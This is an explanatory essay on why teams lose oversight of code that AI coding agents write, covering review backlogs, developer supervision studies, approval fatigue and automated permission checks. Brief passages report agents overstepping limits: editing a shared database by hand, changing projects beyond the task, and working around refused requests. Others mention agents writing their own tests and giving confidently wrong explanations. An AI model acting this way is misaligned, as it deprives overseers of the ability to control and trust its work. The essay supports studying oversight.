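# Why teams lose track of the code that AI agents write

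## What it takes to know the state of a codebase

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits the result with little or no step-by-step direction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Software teams adopted them quickly in 2025 and 2026, and many teams now have trouble answering ordinary questions about their own software. Oversight loss means that the people responsible for code can no longer say what agents changed, why they changed it, or whether the changes are sound.

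Suppose a developer at a company that sells subscriptions asks an agent to let customers pause their plan. The agent makes a working change of 600 lines across 14 files and briefly reports that customers can pause and resume, billing skips paused accounts, and all tests pass. The developer reads this summary, tries the new button, and accepts the change.

She now knows what she asked for, that the feature works in the one case she tried, that the tests passed, and how the agent described its work. She does not know what happens to a customer who pauses with an unpaid invoice, that a pause ends after 90 days, a limit she never requested, or that the agent edited an existing test. She could find most of this, but not all, in an hour or two of reading.

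### From request to production

The company keeps its code in a repository, which GitHub's glossary compares to a project's folder. It holds all the project's files and each file's revision history. The agent works on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main code alone, and saves its work in commits, each with an identifier, a time, an author and usually a brief message. The diff is the set of lines that the change adds and removes. A pull request presents the diff to the team as a proposal. Automated checks then run on it, including tests, style rules, type checks and builds, often under the name continuous integration, or CI. Many teams also require a colleague's approval. Merging the pull request accepts the change into the main code, from which the company builds production, the version its customers use. If the change turns out badly, someone can revert it by making a further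 change that undoes it.

A developer who reads only the summary relies heavily on the green marks beside the checks, and those marks cover less than they seem to. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the team requires that check. A passing test means only that the code did what the test expects, and in this case the agent helped write the tests too.

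The state of a codebase also includes the tools and settings around the repository that matter when something breaks, such as databases, server configuration and access rights. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent's command can delete data, and a file it reads can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. A developer can therefore miss both even after reading the diff carefully.

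### What the code is, why it is so, and how it came to be so

Knowing a codebase means being able to answer all of these, and a team can lose any one answer while keeping the others.

Reading code and its history doesn't always reveal the reasons behind it. The developer goes back, reads all 600 lines, finds the 90-day limit and sees that the agent added it in its second commit. She now knows what the code does and where the limit came from. She still can't tell whether 90 days comes from a payment provider's rules or an accounting requirement, or is just a plausible number the model produced, though she may find out if she removes the limit.

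A team can just as easily lose track of what the code does now. For example, it might write a good design note for account pausing and keep the session log, which records the agent's instructions, commands and outputs. Agents might then merge thirty more changes, four of them to billing. The team may still remember why pausing exists and be able to look up how the first version was built, but not know whether billing now skips a paused account or charges it zero.

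A team can also understand the code line by line, and be able to defend every choice in it, without knowing its history. For example, an agent whose first attempt at a feature failed might have altered the shared test database by hand without anyone on the team knowing. This workaround got past the failure without fixing its cause, so the feature works until a new colleague sets up a fresh database that lacks the change.

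Some of these losses are much easier to repair than others. Anyone with enough time can recover the contents by reading and running the code. The history survives only if a person or tool recorded it as it happened. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* warns that decisions made with an assistant inside a developer's own editor are "untracked and lost to time unless committed", and GitHub deletes the detailed results of checks from its servers after 410 days. Reasons are even harder to recover, because they must first have existed in someone's head or notes. It isn't clear that anyone ever had a reason for the 90-day limit.

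### Naur's argument

The best-known argument that program text cannot carry all of this knowledge is Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur held that the primary result of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and other documents are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is as it is, and can respond sensibly when someone wants the program changed.

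Naur's argument depends mostly on what happens when a program has to change. There are usually many ways to make a program do something new that all behave correctly, but some extend the existing design and others are patches stuck onto it. To tell them apart, a programmer must see how the new demand resembles what the program already handles. Naur thought that nobody could reduce such resemblances to written criteria, any more than the resemblance between two faces, so no set of rules or documents could replace a person who has the theory. The subscription company may already have this problem. Perhaps its billing code had a general notion of account status all along, and pausing needed only one more status and 40 lines. Customers would notice no difference, and the tests would pass either way.

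Naur drew on two cases that he knew first-hand or from people who did. In one, group B tried to extend a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) written by group A. B had the annotated source, extensive written design discussion, and A's personal advice. Several times, B proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity". A's members spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

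His other case was a system of some 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Programmers who had worked on it full time for years diagnosed its faults from memory and the annotated code, and could think of no further documentation that would help. The groups who operated particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the original programmers solved easily.

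Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if computers go on running it, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, because the programmers would build a theory while doing the work. Agents make a rewrite far easier, but they remove that benefit by doing the work in the programmers' place.

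Two anecdotes can't establish that documents must always fail, and recent authors have more faith in them. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating knowledge as something that can exist without a knower, and argues that code holds it unusually well because a machine can check it. In one of his examples, a small radiotherapy program contains a constant measured on one treatment machine. A comment gives the date of the measurement, and a test repeats the measurement and fails if the machine has drifted. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) restates Naur's position for programming with agents, with the programmer alone responsible for carrying the theory, and contrasts it with the view that well-composed prose can convey a theory very effectively.

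Both replies are persuasive about what a careful team could write down. Monperrus's example records where a number came from as well as its value, but the technique suits facts that a program can measure. A test that holds the pause limit at 90 days protects the number without recording the reason for it. The evidence on what teams actually write down supports Naur. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, of whom only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review. One can reject Naur's claim that a theory is impossible to express in principle and still expect most of it to go unwritten.

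### What writing and reviewing used to supply

Teams got by with thin documentation partly because developers learned most of what they needed by writing the code. To build the pause feature by hand, the developer would have had to open those 14 files, find where billing decides whom to charge, and work out what to do about unpaid invoices, because the code would not run until she did. She would have broken a test and learned what behaviour it protected, or asked a colleague why refunds work the way they do. To choose names and boundaries, she would have had to decide what a "paused" customer is. *What Is Code?* describes code as a "conceptual model of the problem domain" as well as a set of instructions to a machine, and whoever typed the code had to form some such model first. Naur made a similar point when he compared learning a program to learning an instrument, which a student does mainly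 by playing under guidance.

Even before agents, teams never knew their code completely. People forgot things, copied code they only half understood, and left for other jobs. But every line had received at least one person's attention. When an agent writes the code, that is no longer guaranteed, and a gap can open between how the system works and what the team understands of it. Some authors call this gap cognitive debt.

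Code review brought in a second person to read the code. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) examined the purpose of review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers and testers, classifying 570 review comments, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness, such as readability, was the top motive for 39%. Passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code were each the top motive for fewer than one in ten. Yet all but one of the interviewees brought up learning without being asked. Managers wanted nobody to be able to change things "secretly", and one wanted "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood.

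Surprisingly, only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% concerned code improvements. Bacchelli and Bird attributed the low share of defect comments to the difficulty of understanding the changes. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of a change, and one senior developer called "understanding the reason of the change" the hardest part of reviewing. Reviewers who already knew the files gave deeper comments. Those who didn't would read the description, try running the code, and quite often ask the author in person.

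These findings come from one company, and the evidence on knowledge-sharing is weaker than that on defects. Only 12 of the 570 comments were clearly about passing on knowledge, and conversations leave few traces, so the case rests largely on what people told the researchers. Practitioners have continued to report that review spreads knowledge. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes review as having worked largely by luck. Reading code was quicker than writing it, so experienced engineers could keep up with what their junior colleagues wrote, and everyone learned how the whole system fit together from the changes they read. If that is right, a tool that finds every defect would replace only part of what review did. A reviewer who asks a colleague about the 90-day limit is also now asking someone who has read only the summary.

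### From suggested lines to delegated tasks

Developers reached this point in stages. GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot as a "pair programmer" that suggested lines or entire functions as a person typed. Next came agents inside the editor, which changed several files at a time while the developer watched and replied. With today's cloud agents, a developer can assign a written task and leave while the agent reads the repository, plans, edits on its own branch, runs the tests and writes the commit messages. In *The third era of AI software development* (February 2026), Michael Truell, whose company makes the code editor Cursor, reported that a year earlier Cursor had 2.5 users of line completion for every agent user, and that it now had two agent users for every completion user. Agents working alone in the cloud created 35% of the pull requests the company merged. Cursor sells these agents and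 its customers are keener on AI than most developers, but broader figures also show substantial use of agents. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on more than 120,000 repositories, that adoption was 22% to 29% in February 2026.

At each stage, the developer approved more work at once and looked at the code less closely. In 2021, a developer who accepted a suggested line was already editing the file. Truell writes that Cursor's cloud agents return "logs, video recordings, and live previews rather than diffs". A developer can judge the pause feature from those without opening any of the 14 files.

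## Why people cannot read everything agents write

The developer with the pause feature could have read all 600 lines in an afternoon, but her agents could have written several more changes of that size by the time she finished. If code arrives faster than a team can read it, the team falls behind and can begin to lose oversight, even if every member reads carefully.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of significant lines per code change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Over the same year, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting for review.

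Adams and colleagues were arguing for a system that merges some low-risk code changes without human review, so they had a reason to stress the backlog. But code changes have been getting larger elsewhere too. Houck cites an analysis by DX, a company that measures developer productivity, in which the median pull request grew by 64%.

### A hypothetical team's week of reading

Suppose ten developers together produce 6,000 lines of code a week, and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Reading everything once takes 20 hours. If the team's output grew as Meta's did, changes would be 2.059 times as long and there would be 1.51 times as many of them, or about 3.1 times as much code. The team would then produce about 18,700 lines a week, which would take about 62 hours to read.

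In earlier research that Houck describes, developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, though they may well spend more in practice. At 7% of a 40-hour week, each developer has 2.8 hours for review, and the team has 28. Before the growth, that was eight hours more than the team needed. After it, 28 hours are enough to review 8,400 lines, or about 45% of the total, and more than 10,000 lines a week go unread.

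The multiplication is rough because Meta's two figures may not describe exactly the same set of diffs. The example also understates the team's reading work in some ways, since it assumes that only one person reads each line, nobody rereads the code after a correction, and nobody spends time on the surrounding code.

The developers could still read everything at this rate of growth if each spent 6.2 hours a week on review instead of 2.8, which many would dislike but could manage. A second year of the same growth would raise this to more than 19 hours, nearly half the working week, and a third year would raise it to more than 40.

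### Anthropic's merge counts and its replacement for Git

Growth at Anthropic looks even steeper. In an engineering post, Anthropic (2026) reported merging an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026, and over 30,000 a day as of September. These counts are for its monorepo, a single repository that most of the company shares.

The two figures imply twelvefold growth in four months, but the later one appears to be a peak. Willison (2026) describes the chart behind them in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, a blog entry with the same title as the company's post. Merges ran at about 17,000 a day in early September and peaked at 30,401 on 9 September. The early September level is roughly seven times May's average and about seventeen times January's level of around 1,000 merges per weekday.

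A merge count is also a poor measure of how much there is to read, because it leaves out the size of each change and the number of people available to read it. Between late May and mid-July, Anthropic moved almost entirely from ordinary pull requests to change requests in Antique, a review tool it built. If people and agents submit smaller changes in Antique, the merge count would rise even if the amount of code stayed the same.

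People also still seem to influence how fast the work moves. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, is surprised that merges slow down at weekends, and Willison's description includes a "Quiet week" at the end of July with fewer than 1,000 merges a day. Agents can work through weekends, so presumably people still start, steer or approve much of what they do.

Whatever the exact rate, it was too much for Git, the standard program for recording a repository's history. Git allows every copy of a repository to be complete, so that developers can work offline. The history of Anthropic's main branch had reached almost 100 GB, and the company's automated checks alone fetched the code about 25 million times a day. According to the company's account, which Newman quotes, Anthropic at one point ran several hundred internal copies of the repository to handle the load. A team of seven then built a replacement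 called Scion, along with Antique and several related tools, and moved the company onto them in five months. Scion is designed for users who are always online, as agents are, and delivers code to the automated checks in seconds, where Git took minutes.

Nobody can speed up human readers in the same way. Figures from CircleCI, a company that sells automated checking, suggest that other teams have the same problem. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the company's newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more than 22 million runs of automated checks in August 2026. Checks on main branches were passing more often after a five-year low, and developers were fixing failures sooner. But most teams were not delivering faster, and activity on feature branches, which hold unmerged work, had risen 40% since the first quarter.

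### What happened at 655 firms

Meta and Anthropic both build AI models and use them heavily, so an ordinary company may have a different experience. The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to monitor their engineering work. The records cover GitHub activity, tasks in the issue tracker Jira, calendars, and the use of AI coding tools. The November 2026 version covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

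Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted agents at different times. They estimate the effect of adoption as the change in an outcome, such as the number of pull requests, at firms that have adopted agents, minus the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or never did.

This works only if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without agents. A firm that bought agents because it was about to expand would break that assumption. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm bought agents depended on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which plausibly had little to do with its growth.

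A software writer, Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these estimates from the November version:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the review itself | +58.5% |
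| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

An August version, with data only to March 2026, reported smaller effects: 30% more lines of code, 23% more pull requests, and no significant rise in resolved issues. The results may differ because agents improved or developers used them more, but the sample of firms also changed.

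Chen and Stratton conclude that review has become the bottleneck, and changes certainly wait longer for it. But their estimates don't fit well with the idea that people have stopped reading. Review labour rose by almost exactly as much as lines of code did. If both estimates are right, the average firm kept review effort per line about the same by shifting effort from coding to review. Reviewers also left more comments on each change, and bug reports did not rise. Two days before writing about the paper, Woodruff had published a claim that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it without proper review, but he withdrew that claim.

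Revisions, as well as volume, could explain slower review. In the August version, a larger share of changes needed revision after a firm adopted agents. Sending a change back to its author delays approval even when reviewers have plenty of time.

The records are limited evidence of reading because GitHub shows when a reviewer commented and approved, but not whether anyone was reading in between. Woodruff adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports in Jira is very different from counting outages.

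These estimates make a large difference to the hypothetical team. With 44% more lines instead of 3.1 times as many, the team needs 28.8 hours a week to read all its code and has 28, so it can read 97%. If everyone keeps reading as carefully as before, the weekly shortfall of 48 minutes becomes a backlog of about 40 hours over a working year. The hours needed and available are this close only because of the round numbers in the example, but the difference between reading 97% and 45% of the code comes entirely from the growth rate.

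The rate that applies to a given team probably depends on how heavily its members use agents. Chen and Stratton measured adoption by whole firms, which include developers who rarely use the tools, and they say this is a likely reason their estimates are on the low side.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), tracks AI use by more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. After developers had moved from autocomplete to interactive agents and then to autonomous ones, their commits had risen by 180%, their projects by 50%, and their releases by only 30%. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap from the same research, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. At that rate, the hypothetical team could read only about a sixth of what it produced.

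The NBER paper attributes the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, but review may not be the only one. A team that is slow to decide what to build, or that releases on a fixed schedule, could see the same pattern.

### What reviewers say they understand

Unlike the hypothetical team, real reviewers can read a line without understanding it. The main evidence for this is self-reported. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

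Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 38% said review had slowed since AI tools arrived, and 25% said it had sped up. CodeRabbit benefits if managers believe that human reviewers can't keep up, so these answers deserve some suspicion.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, a finding that is less helpful to a company selling an alternative to human review. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code rather than every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

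A team can therefore have a person look at every pull request and still merge a lot of code that nobody fully understands. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that people skim because they cannot read it all line by line and still do the rest of their job. His account is hard to reconcile with the longer reviews and extra comments at Chen and Stratton's firms, and records from 655 companies are stronger evidence of what people do than the opinions of 377 respondents. But GitHub does not record whether a reviewer understood a change, whereas LeadDev asked respondents about this.

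### The choices left to a team

A team that can't keep up can slow down, read faster, read less, or let machines do the reviewing.

Slowing down means merging only as much as people can read. For the hypothetical team, that is 8,400 lines a week, still 40% more than it wrote before the growth. Developers can raise this limit by coding less and reviewing more, as the average firm in Chen and Stratton's data seems to have done. Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might expect, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in that data, and new colleagues need time to learn the code.

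Managers will also see how much output they lose to slow review. In Chen and Stratton's projections, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that firms will pursue the larger increase by making review look faster, for example by approving more changes automatically. The time to approval would then fall just as it would if reviewers had become quicker.

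At Meta's rate of growth, the hypothetical team would have to read about 670 lines an hour, more than double its old speed, to read everything in 28 hours. Better preparation could make some of that increase possible. Houck recommends small changes, a clear description of what changed and why, and automated checks before a person looks. Agents could do all of this, but so far changes have tended to get longer, and 67% of LeadDev's respondents said their pull requests had grown. Without better preparation, a team that reads faster is probably skimming.

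A team can also have people review only the 45% of lines that most need it and rely on automated checks to merge the rest. The team then has to know which lines need review, but in LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

The Claude Code team at Anthropic has gone furthest in handing review to machines, which now do most of the reading. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in the team's codebase, which is separate from the monorepo, more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Because merges grew so much, the total number of reverts probably changed much less than the share did.

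This is a favourable case because the team builds the tool that does the reviewing. Reverts also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed, and a drop in reverts doesn't show that review still spreads knowledge of the code through the team.

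## How developers supervise agents in practice

Developers can limit what an agent may do, agree on a plan with it, and watch it work. Reading the diff is their last chance to catch a mistake before the merge. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the fullest account of how developers do these things. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used agents at least weekly. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

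Interviews with so few people can't show how common a practice is, but two surveys from 2026 give a better idea. Wu and colleagues questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*.

### Before the agent starts

The interviewees set limits through the agent's settings and its instruction file, a file in the repository that describes how the project works. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another called the instruction file the most important asset and revised it constantly. Others never changed the default settings.

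Several of the developers felt that they had little control whatever they set, because agents sometimes followed instructions and sometimes did not. Most guided agents through the wording of each request and made little use of standing instructions. One used an agent that another team had configured and could not choose which model it ran.

Restricting an agent's access doesn't control what it does with the access it has. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals.

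The limits developers set on agents also vary more by developer than by activity. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and security work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. A team that lets each developer set these limits may therefore supervise its riskiest work no more closely than its documentation.

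Once the limits are in place, developers spend most of their preparation on planning. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed asked the agent for a plan, questioned it, and split the task into pieces they could test separately. Some wrote the crucial lines themselves and left the rest to the agent. One learned not to be completely hands-off after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one in another part.

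Developers often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, or when supplying it would take longer than writing the code. One interviewee gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent will write code that stops at T, while an engineer would see that the length of the break should be adjustable. For the pause feature, the 90-day limit and the unpaid invoices would have been easiest to settle during planning, provided the developer or the agent thought to raise them.

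### During and after the run

Most interviewees rarely watched an agent work. At most, they glanced at its log, and they noticed problems from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. The explanations agents gave while working could sound confident but be wrong, which one developer estimated happened about 10% of the time. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so developers stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

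In surveys, however, most developers say they supervise agents as they work. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69% said they stepped in while an agent worked, but 40% also said they let agents run with little monitoring. These findings are compatible if "watching" includes looking at a window every few minutes, and neither survey measured how long anyone looked.

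When developers did step in, they usually did so because the work was going in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues found that 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for, compared with 34% who had stopped a risky command.

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees discussed checking the result more than any other part of supervision. They read diffs file by file, ran the program and its tests, and sometimes asked another model to judge the work. One interviewee approved every line because coworkers made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

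The developers found the code hard to check because they hadn't written it. One spent a surprisingly long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction, they also had to reread all the code, since the agent might have changed other parts while fixing the one they had pointed out. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

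### Four shortcuts

The interviewees used four shortcuts to get through all this checking. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because no one could check everything. Each is sensible in some circumstances, but the imaginary pause feature shows how each can also go wrong.

Some developers treated the plan they had approved as a record of the work. They judged the result against it and ignored what the agent did in between. This is reasonable when the plan is specific enough to compare with the diff and leaves the agent few decisions. But suppose the plan is for billing to check the existing account status. While working, the agent finds that the nightly invoice job can't read that status, so it adds a separate "paused" flag. The feature works, so the developer has no reason to notice the change. A month later, a support worker pauses an account with an internal tool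 that sets the status but not the flag, so the invoice job still bills the customer.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This is reasonable when someone who knows the requirement has written or checked the tests and they cover the cases that matter. The argument is much weaker when the agent writes both the code and the tests, even if it never weakens a test to make it pass. Suppose a customer pays for a year on 1 January and pauses for March and April. The company intends the renewal date to move to 1 March, but the agent assumes that pauses don't affect customers who have already paid, so its code and its test both keep the date at 1 January. The test passes even though the customer loses two months of paid service.

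Developers coped with too much information mainly by skimming. They looked over function names and inputs, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. Someone who knows the code can spot a missing file or a pointless function this way in seconds, but a skim won't reveal an error that leaves the code's outline unchanged. Suppose a customer's account pause ends on 1 June, the day billing runs. The function that decides whether an account is paused has the right name and inputs, but it counts the end date as part of the pause, so every customer whose pause ends on a billing day gets a free month.

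Finally, developers deferred to agents in areas they didn't know well. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Another gave two agents the same request and was reassured when they agreed. Deferring makes sense for a prototype, or wherever a developer can easily test the result and undo it. It is riskier with, for example, a payment library that the developer has never used. Suppose the agent writes code that resends a charge if the network times out. Usually this helps, but sometimes the first charge went through and only the reply got lost, so the customer pays twice. An experienced payments developer would look for the identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeated request, but this developer doesn't know it exists, and a second agent that has learned from similar examples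 might leave it out too.

Using several shortcuts together adds less protection than it seems to, because the plan, the tests and the summary often come from the same agent, and a single misreading of the request can affect all three. In the case of the annual customer, all three would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Some actions, such as deleting a database, do damage at once, so checking the result comes too late. Permission prompts are meant to catch these actions. The tool pauses, shows the developer the proposed action, and waits for her to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code by default prompted the developer before every file write and shell command, so she couldn't start a large task and walk away.

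Almost all of an agent's requests for approval are harmless, which makes them hard to read carefully. Suppose one in 500 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A developer needs about 83 minutes of reading, spread over 500 interruptions, to catch one dangerous request. Meanwhile, every approval has turned out fine, the agent is waiting, and the next request looks much like the last. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. In their survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default.

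Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and describes two ways users avoided it. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm but which takes work to configure, or turn off all approval prompts, which is unsafe in most situations.

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Someone who read every request would also approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. One prompt partway through each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or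 more prompts.

Those testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, so developers at work may do better. The drop within a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the results, which it published to justify a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic check.

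Many users had already stopped answering permission prompts one at a time. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% as they gained experience. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Some developers seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

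Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and heavier use of agents did not explain the gap.

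Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" by default. A separate model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to prompting the developer for approval. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers. Willison agrees that this is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% still got through. Auto mode also offers little protection against an agent that builds the wrong thing without doing anything dangerous, which is what developers most often step in to correct.

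### What the older research says about supervising automation

Engineers met these problems in factories and aircraft long before coding agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators in industrial control rooms who monitored an automatic system and had to take over when it failed. Designers automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, but left people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

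Bainbridge drew on experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Forcing operators to keep a log didn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who only monitors also loses practice, so is least skilled when the plant is behaving most unusually. Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

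She also argued that if a computer was used because it decided faster and better than people, nobody could check in real time whether its decisions were right. The operator could judge only whether they looked acceptable.

In 1995 the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran an experiment on one part of this problem. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made it fail. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had kept made a large difference to their awareness, and Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from actively working out the situation to passively receiving information about it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate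 arrangements in which people and computers share a task.

A developer reviewing code has much more time to catch a mistake than an operator supervising a chemical plant. The operator may have seconds or minutes before a process gets out of control, but a pull request can wait until the next day. The developer can read the code twice, run it with different inputs, ask a colleague, and revert it if necessary. Missing a mistake while the agent is running therefore matters much less, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees were often sensible not to watch.

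That advantage doesn't extend to an agent's other actions. An agent can delete a database or leak a password before anyone reviews what it did, and only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. Code also loses that advantage once it is running. If billing fails on the first of the month, the developer who accepted the pause feature from its summary is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, and has to work out how the system behaves while customers are receiving wrong bills.

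Bainbridge's point about judging decisions only by whether they look acceptable also applies to code, since 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. The half-hour limit on attention applies less well, because it concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent produces a constant stream of text. It applies better to a long series of harmless permission prompts with one dangerous command among them.

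### Longer runs

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their interviewees didn't need to watch the agent work because they delegated small tasks. The agent finished quickly and left little to check. An overnight run takes hours and leaves much more to check.

Long runs were rare at the start of 2026. In its February research, Anthropic found that half of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it fell somewhat after mid-January. By August, Anthropic was describing models that run for hours on large tasks, and research agents at the robotics company Nuro that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. These are a vendor's examples, and they don't show how common long runs have become.

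Developers also run several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to, but he goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing something else tended to agree more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.24) and doesn't show which causes which.

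As runs get longer, people seem to approve fewer individual steps. In Anthropic's February figures for companies that build their own agents on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. A developer can supervise a long run without watching it if the agent asks about the right things.

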